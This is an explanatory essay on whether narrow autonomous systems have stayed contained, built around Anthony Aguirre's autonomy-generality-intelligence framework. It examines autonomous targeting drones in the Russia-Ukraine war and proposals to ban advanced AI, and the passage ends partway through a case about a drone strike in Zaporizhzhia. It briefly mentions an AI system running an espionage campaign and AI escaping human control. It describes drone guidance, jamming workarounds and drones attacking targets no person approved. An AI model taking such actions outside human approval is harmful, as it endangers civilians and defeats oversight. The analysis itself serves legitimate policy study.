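# Autonomous drones, targeting software and AI-driven cyber operations since 2022: has narrow autonomy stayed contained?

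## The claim that narrow autonomy is contained, and how to test it

A narrow autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, but only within one task or a small family of tasks. Self-driving cars and programs that trade shares are examples. Since 2022, armies and hackers have used software with some autonomy in war and espionage, though not all of it is narrow. Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war finish attacks on their own, and some reportedly choose their own targets. Israel's army has used software that proposes targets in Gaza. An AI system ran much of an espionage campaign in 2025, and automated intrusions into computer networks followed in 2026.

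These cases bear on a dispute over whether a ban on the most advanced AI should also cover narrow systems. Several proposals would leave narrow systems legal. One argument for doing so is that they have acted on their own for years and none has caused a catastrophe. If that is right, a ban can be limited to general systems, which makes it easier to agree on. But if narrow systems are dangerous, such a ban would leave them to whatever other rules happen to apply.

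### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) draws the clearest line between what to ban and what to spare. Aguirre, a physicist, argues against building AI that is smarter than humans, general and autonomous all at once. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and defined as "human-level AI". He finds that definition unhelpful because people differ enormously in what they can do, and because AI is already far beyond them at some tasks and well behind at others. He instead reads the three letters as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, only humans currently combine high levels of all three, and a machine that did so could replace people outright and escape their control.

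An appendix to the essay turns these into working criteria. Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Autonomous vehicles and trading bots qualify. Generality is strong if the system performs tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. This excludes autonomous vehicles and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre adds that a system also counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This matters for language models because a model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody connects it to tools.

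On this account, narrowness makes a system's scope predictable, but not its results. A top chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will not do anything except play chess. That is enough predictability for chess. It is much less comforting in a weapon, because people can predict that it will attack but perhaps not whom it will hit.

### Two properties out of three

Aguirre's reassuring examples are each strong in only one property. The least problematic systems he lists in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his essay on the Keep The Future Human site, include an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is capable but narrow and very controllable. Systems with two properties, he writes, have "wider application but higher risk and will require major efforts to manage".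 Calling something a tool does not make it safe, either. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and his point is only that the chainsaw is not dangerous by nature.

Even so, AlphaGo is a borderline case. In an interview that the podcast network TWiT wrote up, Aguirre named AlphaGo and self-driving cars as systems that already show significant autonomy in a narrow domain.

His regulatory scheme spells out what "major efforts" would involve. For a system strong in one property, the developer has no obligations before training. Before release it may need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, depending on risk and use. For a system strong in two, the developer must register with a national authority before training, then win approval for a safety case and for independent audits in every country where people can use the system. The Future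 of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found, uses the same three properties and calls for numerical risk estimates for systems with two. Its model is the American rule for nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. For a system with all three, the Institute would require mathematical proof that people can control it, which amounts to a ban for now because the Institute also holds that nobody knows how to control such a system.

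Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm whether or not anyone proves them at fault. A narrow autonomous system such as a self-driving car would keep the considerable regulation it already has, without the extra liability.

In a footnote to the essay, Aguirre allows that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. So a single property can be enough to worry him when the use is dangerous, and it is hard to see why a weapon would be treated more leniently. He also criticizes the European Union's AI Act for exempting military AI, and says that AI in weaponry and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not".

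### The stronger claim, and who makes it

Aguirre leaves two-property systems outside the ban on condition that somebody manages them. The "two-property claim" is the stronger view that a system lacking at least one of the three properties is, for that reason, safe enough to leave outside a ban, even if nobody manages it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe, comes closest to stating the claim. The host of The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, asked him what people would do if everyone agreed with him. He answered that they would not build general superintelligence and would get all the economic and knowledge benefits from narrow superintelligent systems. This is the two-property claim with generality as the missing property. A reason for it appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he says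 that the victim of a hack gets a new password and credit card and moves on, whereas a failure of general superintelligence allows no second chance. His point is about recovery, and in making it he concedes that narrow systems will fail. It applies better to a stolen card number than to the people a weapon kills, who do not recover, although the society around them may.

Other campaigners exempt narrow systems without claiming that they are safe. PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to training the most powerful models, says its proposal does not target narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically or write code, but not image classifiers in self-driving cars. It also warns that an exemption for "narrow" AI gives developers a strong incentive to stretch the definition, so its proposal leaves the word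 undefined and relies on other conditions.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly allows "safe, application-specific AI activities" such as self-driving cars. But its main limit is on the amount of computation used in training. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Aguirre puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He puts AlphaFold, a narrow system, at a hundred-thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²⁰, which is one-fiftieth of the level at which monitoring starts. Software that has to run on a cheap drone could well need even less training computation, so it would escape the training limits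 without anyone having to ask whether it was safe.

The examples in these exemptions are civilian: cancer scans, cars and image classifiers. But a classifier that finds tumours can use the same technique as one that finds tanks, and a rule based only on how narrow the software is cannot distinguish between them.

### The argument from the record

The case for sparing narrow autonomy on grounds of experience has three steps.

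1. Narrow autonomous systems have been in use for years.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. So the class is safe enough to leave outside a ban.

None of the proposals above explicitly rests on this argument. Max Tegmark, another physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, came close to stating its first premise on Democracy Now! in July 2026. He said that machines with very narrow intelligence have long existed, and that the pocket calculator he had at age ten multiplied better than he ever will. He rightly drew no conclusion about safety from this, because a calculator has no autonomy. Self-driving cars and trading bots are better evidence because they have some.

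Whether the second premise is true depends on what "catastrophe" means. Scher and colleagues distinguish dangers that humanity would probably survive, such as large cyberattacks, from AI that permanently disempowers or kills everyone. If only the latter counts, the premise is true but gives no reason to favour narrow systems over general ones, because no AI of either kind has done that. The argument needs a lower bar that events since 2022 can be measured against, something like mass death or the long failure of services that a country depends on.

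The argument then infers from a clean record that the whole class of systems is safe. Suppose each deployment has the same independent chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of seeing none in *n* deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at 95% confidence a clean record rules out only values of *p* above roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 deployments without a catastrophe, *p* could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate we would expect about 300 catastrophes in 100,000 deployments. Real deployments are also not independent. Copies of one program share its flaws, so a thousand copies working in similar conditions give less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

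The arithmetic also depends on future systems resembling past ones, and the systems deployed since 2022 differ from most earlier ones in three ways. They are more autonomous, taking over parts of an attack that used to need a pilot or a skilled hacker. They are more numerous, so rare failures have more chances to occur and small harms can add up. And their users intend them to do harm. Years of safe driving by autonomous cars show that engineers can make malfunctions rare, but that is almost no evidence about attack drones, which may kill people while working as intended. If narrow autonomy has stayed contained even in these deployments, the argument from the record is much stronger than it would be from civilian systems alone.

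### Four tests of containment

"Contained" can mean several things, and people who disagree about a case are often using different ones. Four questions separate them.

The test of function is whether the system did only what its operators set it to do. Narrow systems should do best on it, since a fixed scope is what makes them narrow. A system can pass and still produce terrible results if its assigned task was terrible.

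One test is whether a person approved each attack, whether a strike or a step in breaking into a network. A system can stay within its function and still fail this test if nobody looked at the particular target before the weapon hit it.

Testing the claim requires knowing how large the harm was and, more importantly, what kept it from being larger. Harm may stay small because the software can do only one thing, but also because the drone carries a small warhead, defenders reacted quickly or the attackers had little money. Only the software's limits directly support the two-property claim, since the other factors can change while the software stays just as narrow.

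One test of containment is whether the technology has spread to other users, because an army that uses a system carefully can't control how the next owner uses it. Aguirre points out that software, unlike hardware, costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be modified instantly. He also warns that a capability is extremely hard to roll back once it has proliferated.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a drone only hits the vehicle its pilot has marked. It keeps to its function, a person approves every strike, and each strike destroys one vehicle. If a dozen armed groups are using the same guidance software in their drones a year later, it has failed on spread, and passing the other tests under its first owner did not prevent that.

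### Degrees of human control

Human control comes in levels. At the strictest level, commonly called a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it.

In a looser arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, which specialists describe as a human on the loop. Here, the attack goes ahead unless the person intervenes. This supervision is useful only while the person has a working connection, a clear picture and enough time. Jamming, radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, can take away all three at once. The drone then either gives up or continues unsupervised, depending on how its makers programmed it.

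With the person out of the loop, nobody approves or watches what the machine does. Even a machine with little intelligence can operate this way. *Notes on autonomous agents from The Army of None*, an unsigned web page, reproduces an example from *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. A robot vacuum cleaner, alone in the house, nudged the bathroom door shut and, unable to detect that it was stuck, stayed trapped until its owner came home.

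How much a person approves at once matters as much as the step at which they approve it. An officer can approve a strike on one truck or strikes on any truck in a valley until dusk, but in the second case the machine chooses the truck. A person with a few seconds per target and no independent way to check it is formally in the loop but may add very little. Keep The Future Human sets a stricter standard for meaningful control, which requires people to stay deeply involved and not delegate the key decisions. Developers of a system that acts alone should be able to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate.

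Approval also means that a person can answer for the result. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reports scholars' concern that harms from autonomous AI are both more important and more difficult to anticipate, especially as accountability becomes harder to trace. After an autonomous strike or intrusion, investigators may therefore be able to establish what the machine hit without finding anyone who chose the target.

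## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after a person picks the target

Ukraine's standard attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel over a radio link. Jamming overwhelms this link with noise on the same frequencies, and the drone then usually misses or crashes. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have therefore turned to terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already chosen.

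Jamming is often worst near the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian troops put portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the link fails on the drone's final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and a delay of two to three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit by hand. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

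Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned", largely because of jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks he was right at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem by letting the drone finish the attack without any link to its operator. Another solution was to fly the drone on a long fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect.

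### How terminal guidance works

Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. An attack with it goes like this:

1. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN code that unlocks the targeting function. Anyone who captures the drone without the code cannot use that function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the level of interference. If the drone runs into jamming on the way, a cruise control holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
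3. The pilot looks for the target in a magnified corner of the picture, confirms it and locks on.
4. The software takes over and dives at the selected point, following the target if it moves.
5. While the link lasts, the pilot can nudge the drone, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone flies on.

In a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm finds the target's position in each new video frame and another steers the drone toward it. A neural network, a program that has learned patterns from examples, keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. A small onboard computer does all of this, so there is no signal for a jammer to block.

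Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels and lose a truck when it drives into shadow or behind trees. Newer ones recognise the object and can find it again. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls the basic technique "not exactly a technological revolution" and compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

The reporter C.J. Chivers watched a test of one such system for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. Its technicians sent a car along some fields. The pilot put a cursor on the car from less than a mile away, engaged the lock and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived at the car, and the pilot took back control just before impact. For half an hour, the driver could not shake off the drone. The conditions were easy,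 with daylight, slow speeds, a clear view and only one vehicle. The tracker follows whatever the pilot marks, and when the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, the screen showed that he could lock on to that too.

NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and by summer 2025 its software could do so over the last 2,000. The extra distance lets the pilot lock on well before the drone reaches the jammers around the target.

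Chivers also describes a strike on a warehouse in Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones when a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa tried a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the camera picture against a map, the two men agreed on the building, and Lipa flipped the switch. The drone lost contact on the way down but still hit the outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers. A person had approved the strike, but neither man could have called it off if a civilian had walked out of the warehouse during the dive.

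### Navigating by the ground

A drone also has to reach the target area, and jammers disrupt satellite navigation as well as radio control. A drone can instead navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images of the route, which the crew loads before launch. In flight, a camera films the roads, rivers and contours below, and the software looks for the stored image that matches. Each image's map location is known, so a match gives the drone's position. Many drones also use visual odometry, which tracks how the ground shifts between frames to estimate how far and in which direction the drone has moved.

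Ukraine's long-range drones need autonomous navigation most, because they must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose to avoid air defences. The Lyutyi is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. When CSIS wrote, it could fly parts of its route alone, but people mostly steered the final approach by hand. With an FPV drone that has a guidance module, a pilot flies it towards the target and the software guides the final approach.

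Visual navigation depends on a clear camera image. A Kyiv Independent reporter watched a test in which one drone photographed a parked car and a cheaper attack drone used the pictures to find it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators did not intervene, and it eventually corrected its course and reached the car.

### What the hit rates are worth

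In the best-known estimates, which come from the CSIS interviews, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a crew can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. CSIS includes the final approach in "autonomous navigation". The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module costs about $50 to $100.

These numbers are consistent. If each drone hits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 15% per drone, eight drones give a 73% chance and nine give 77%, compared with 75% for one guided drone. If an FPV drone costs $500, a figure Schmidt has used, eight or nine drones cost $4,000 to $4,500, while one guided drone costs at most $600.

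This calculation treats each attempt as independent, which is wrong if the same jammer faces every drone. At Borysivka, whatever stopped the first drone probably stopped the second. Eight or nine unguided drones may therefore be too few against a well-protected target, and guidance would then help more than calculated here. It helps a good pilot much less. A pilot who hits 30% of the time needs four drones for the same 75% chance, and one who hits half the time needs only two. Technicians who work with AI-guided weapons told Chivers that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. So guidance may mainly let ordinary soldiers get results that only experts got before. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day.

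The hit rates are estimates from people who use or sell these systems. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies told CSIS that the figures were right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. Other figures come from sellers. The Fourth Law's founder told Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had gone from 20% to 80% with his products, and a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, summarised in DroneXL (2026), claims over 70% direct hits. The rates also depend on whether they count every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. "Hit" may be a loose term too, since Ukrainian operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and not on a tank's weakest point. A large improvement is very likely, if only because both armies keep buying the technology, but its exact size is uncertain.

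### From a few thousand drones to a campaign

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Russia had started in the second half of 2023 with the Lancet-3, a drone that could lock on to a target's image.

Early results disappointed both sides. On 2 June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that tracks the war daily, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. The Institute had good evidence for this. After testing such drones for almost two years, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". His quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and following a moving one, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both armies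 had put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead.

The judgement about scale was out of date within months. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. By April 2026 Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees, according to a source close to their maker quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Pilots also reported hits they could not have made by hand. One with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that his crew "simply could not hit" an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance.

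Other parts of the assessment have proved more accurate. The Institute did not expect AI drones to replace ordinary FPV drones soon, and at the end of 2025 Chivers still found that drones under full human control were far more numerous and caused most battlefield wounds. The Institute also suggested that AI drones might first be used against particular kinds of target. The same manufacturer who complained about quadcopters had said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther, and the largest growth came from that type. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that nobody has yet fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike.

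Most of this growth comes from the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone about two metres across that costs roughly $6,000 and flies into its target. It is made by Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, and the basic version reaches about 50 kilometres. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, said his unit's technicians had extended the range to up to 250 kilometres by changing the engine and adding Starlink satellite terminals. They began tests in early winter and sent the modified drones into combat in January or February 2026.

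The corps uses that range to attack supplies where they are most concentrated. Near the front, the officer said, supplies travel in backpacks and cars, and Russia may lose only 40 litres of fuel when a car is destroyed. Much farther back, they travel in tankers that carry several tons, along more road than Russia can protect. Units divide the roads into sections and send drones out in "hunting mode" with a list of priority vehicle types. Before takeoff, a Hornet crew may know only the kind of target it wants, while an FPV crew often knows its specific target.

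In May 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April. On 2 September, a defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months (about 110 a day), and that most of the strikes had used AI guidance and targeting. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, says the targets were "inside Russia", but other accounts of the campaign mostly describe strikes on roads in occupied Ukraine.

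The total rests on one unnamed source, and public evidence covers only a fraction of it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that analysts had assessed 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The two numbers measure different things, since many Hornets presumably miss, get shot down or hit something without leaving public footage. Still, Russian sources also describe a serious problem. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who admits that logistics is "seriously disrupted". It also quotes a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%.

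### Who approves a Hornet strike

Published accounts differ on how much the Hornet does alone. The strongest claim is Khomenko's headline, *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*. *Middle-strike operations* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, is nearly as strong, describing the Hornet and two similar drones as able to scan the terrain and identify targets independently in the final kilometres. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can select its own target without a connection to the pilot, but added that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment to France 24.

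In other accounts, a person stays in charge. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on press reports and Russian studies of wreckage, says that the operator sees on-screen prompts about the objects the software has detected and decides which to attack. Janes's source close to the maker was discussing the Bumblebee, but also said that the company's position is not to support fully autonomous target selection or engagement.

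The accounts that call the Hornet autonomous mostly describe what it can do, while the others describe how people use it, which explains most of their disagreement. In his interview, the Azov officer said the software can recognise a type of target and engage it without the operator, and that "technically men can be out of this loop". His unit's policy, however, is that only the operator decides to strike, because it does not want to rely too heavily on AI.

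This is good evidence about one corps, though it comes from a single anonymous officer with an obvious interest in sounding responsible, and it doesn't establish what other units do with their Hornets. It does show that human approval here is a rule and not a technical limit, so an army can drop it without changing the software. Early in 2025, Ukrainian officers gave a more practical reason for the same restraint. A researcher who had interviewed them reported in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that every branch kept humans in the loop because it did not yet trust the technology, a reason that weakens as the technology improves.

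The rule also depends on a working link, since an operator 200 kilometres away can only approve what he can see. Starlink and other systems currently provide that link, and according to Forces News the Hornet sends pictures back on unusual radio frequencies once it is far behind the front. If Russia learns to cut these links, crews will have to choose between losing the drone and letting it attack without approval. At a 2025 event transcribed by the Milken Institute (2025), Schmidt said he had once thought it would be enough to build drones that find and hit targets with AI, but had learned that operators need to see the target for themselves. He later predicted to Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, that people would increasingly supervise such systems without authorising each shot, and that every serious military would rather have a cut-off drone finish its attack than become useless.

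Even with a link, the operator has little time to reconsider. Shumlianskyi says the Hornet locks on at 300 to 500 metres and dives at up to 200 kilometres an hour, which leaves roughly five to nine seconds before impact at top speed.

### Misses, wrong targets and civilians

Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites this as one of several glitches in the drone's lock-on mode. Shumlianskyi reports that Hornets have also missed, in some cases because the automatic dive didn't account for small obstacles or the drone couldn't turn sharply enough.

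He also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. He infers that soldiers may be on its list of priority targets, but the operator could have redirected the drone, or its lock could have shifted from a vehicle to the people beside it. If the operator redirected the drone, a person chose the new target, but if the lock shifted, the drone attacked people whom nobody had selected. That attack would fail the test of human approval even though an operator had approved the original strike.

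Russian crews now try to cause such errors. They have painted trucks in zebra stripes and swirling patterns. Experts cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* say these should confuse software trained on the usual shapes and camouflage of military vehicles. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Neither side has published results that would show who is right.

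Mistakes about people are harder to rule out. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the AI on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". CSIS describes one guidance kit that recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, but recognising a van does not show who is in it. As long as an operator chooses the target, the operator has to judge from video of a moving vehicle whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians.

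The Russian designer Dmitry Kuzyakin alleges that the Hornet chooses its own targets and hits civilians. Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, on the Russian state outlet Vesti, reports his claim that the Americans had handed target selection entirely to code that aims at buses. But in the words quoted there, Kuzyakin says only that a bus, even one full of children, might come under attack because nobody knows what the software will do. In October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he dismissed the idea that the Hornet has "smart AI" and said it runs preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a preset algorithm could still pick out a bus, but they are weak evidence that an algorithm has done so.

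The Wall Street Journal's *The Russia-Ukraine Air War Has Entered a New, Deadlier Phase* reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's long-range strikes were killing civilians, though not on the scale of Russia's. Those strikes hit refineries, factories and the warehouses of online shops, where a drone can kill workers even when it flies exactly where its operators sent it. Such deaths are little evidence of how often terminal guidance fails, but they show that accurate guidance protects civilians only if the people choosing the targets avoid endangering them.

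### A narrow task that spread

The Fourth Law treats terminal guidance as the first of five steps. In the second, a drone drops a bomb and returns to its pilot. The last three are software that finds targets automatically, navigation without satellites, and automatic takeoff and landing. Some makers are already further along, including those whose drones reportedly choose their own targets. But the basic task has changed little since 2023, when the Lancet tracked a marked vehicle and flew into it. The Hornet can also navigate and recognize vehicle types, but it still uses these abilities only to find a target and hit it.

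Apart from the lock errors, this technology has mostly stayed contained in function, but its use has grown from a small share of Ukraine's drones in 2024 to thousands of mid-range attacks a month in 2026. Its narrow function probably helped it spread. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the software runs on cheap chips, and because each module does only one job, dozens of manufacturers can fit the same one to different drones. A more general system would need a larger computer, and at today's prices few armies would put one on a drone they expect to lose on its first flight.

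## Drones reported to choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person marks a truck and the drone follows it. For a drone that selects its own target, people choose an area to search and describe what to attack there, and the software decides what fits the description. Drones of this kind have reportedly killed people at least twice, in a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut around the middle of 2024 and in a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for both cases is weaker than the headlines suggest, and in Zaporizhzhia the software had much less to choose from.

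### From a score to an attack

The drone selects targets with an image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects such as tanks. During the flight, the software picks out shapes in the camera image and scores how closely each one matches a category it has learned. In the scenario that opens Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, when a score reaches an "engagement threshold", the drone locks on and dives under ordinary terminal guidance.

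People set the threshold before launch. A high threshold makes the drone fly past real targets, and a low one makes it attack things that merely resemble them. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press his software's scores for pictures of Russian combat vehicles. Some vehicles in the foreground scored 90%, but those farther away scored lower, so a threshold of 85% would miss many distant ones. The score measures resemblance to the training pictures. A score of 90% can be relied on to mean that the software is right nine times out of ten only if somebody has checked its scores against real results in similar conditions.

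Developers and soldiers mostly describe errors in which the software fails to detect a target. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Detection gets much worse when the target is only a few pixels wide. Snow can also cause errors if the model was trained on too few snowy images, and Russian crews have repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them to stop software from recognising them.

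The same weaknesses can make a civilian vehicle look military. From far away, a lorry loaded with pipes may be a dozen pixels that look much like a rocket launcher, and a classifier trained only on military categories has no civilian label to give it. Sharper cameras would help with that error, but not with one that arises because soldiers near the front also use ordinary cars. If the training pictures include those cars as targets, the software learns to treat a car as a target, even when it belongs to a family. Nobody seems to have documented a drone's classifier making either mistake in this war, but that is only slightly reassuring, because nobody is watching through the camera when such a drone has no video link.

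The share of a drone's targets that are civilian depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the military vehicles it sees and 5% of the civilian ones (both rates are invented). On a stretch of front where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 720 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so less than 1% of its targets are civilian. On a road farther back, where only 100 of every 1,000 are military, it flags 80 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones, so 36% of its targets are civilian. Good results at the front would therefore be poor evidence of how the same drone would perform on the supply roads that Hornets now attack.

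An operator with a video link could look at those 45 vehicles and reject many of them. Once the link is gone, nobody can reject a target or call off the attack. Engineers can program limits in advance, such as a boundary or a time after which the drone aborts, but a boundary doesn't protect a bus that drives inside it. The crew at Borysivka also lost the ability to stop their drone, but only during its final dive at a building they had just examined. If a drone flies for ten minutes before it starts searching, what its crew knows about the area is at least ten minutes old, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that time.

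### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX, he spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian Embassy in London. He said the Ukrainian military had carried out the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

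The test used ten quadcopters. According to dev.ua's summary of Kokhanovskyy's account, they were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Afterwards, people flew piloted drones into the area to see what had happened, and he reported that they found "a couple of soldiers" and one truck hit. He described it as a one-time test.

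This account rests entirely on his statements, which are still the only evidence that soldiers have died this way, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* pointed out in August. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* nevertheless treats the deaths as established, and other retellings change "a couple" to exactly two dead, or to several.

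The check by piloted drones is useful but limited. Footage of a wrecked truck and bodies does not show which weapon hit them, and this was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. Ten drones for about three targets is a hit rate of 30% at best, and the account does not explain what happened to the other seven. Some may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the inspecting pilots never saw. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains why these questions are unlikely to be settled. The test was new because the drones worked without a data link, and such drones may leave no operator's log or video.

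Kokhanovskyy's account seems plausible, even though the Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025, a year after the supposed test, that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. In the mode he described, a drone would hit everything in an area, so its software would only have to detect a person or a vehicle, not identify whose side they were on. That is much easier than picking out Russian trucks on a road with mixed traffic. The account also fits what a drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press in the spring of 2026, that both sides already had the capability but were not using it widely.

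Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants looser rules for them, so he has an interest in people believing that they work. But the result he claimed was modest, and someone inventing a success would probably not add that it happened only once. The test may well have taken place roughly as he says. His account does not show how well the software chose targets, because the drone was told to kill everything. Under those instructions no target could be wrong, including any civilians or Ukrainian soldiers in the area.

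### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small, mass-produced winged attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone left wreckage, and the New York Times reported on 24 August that, according to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, it had chosen its final target itself.

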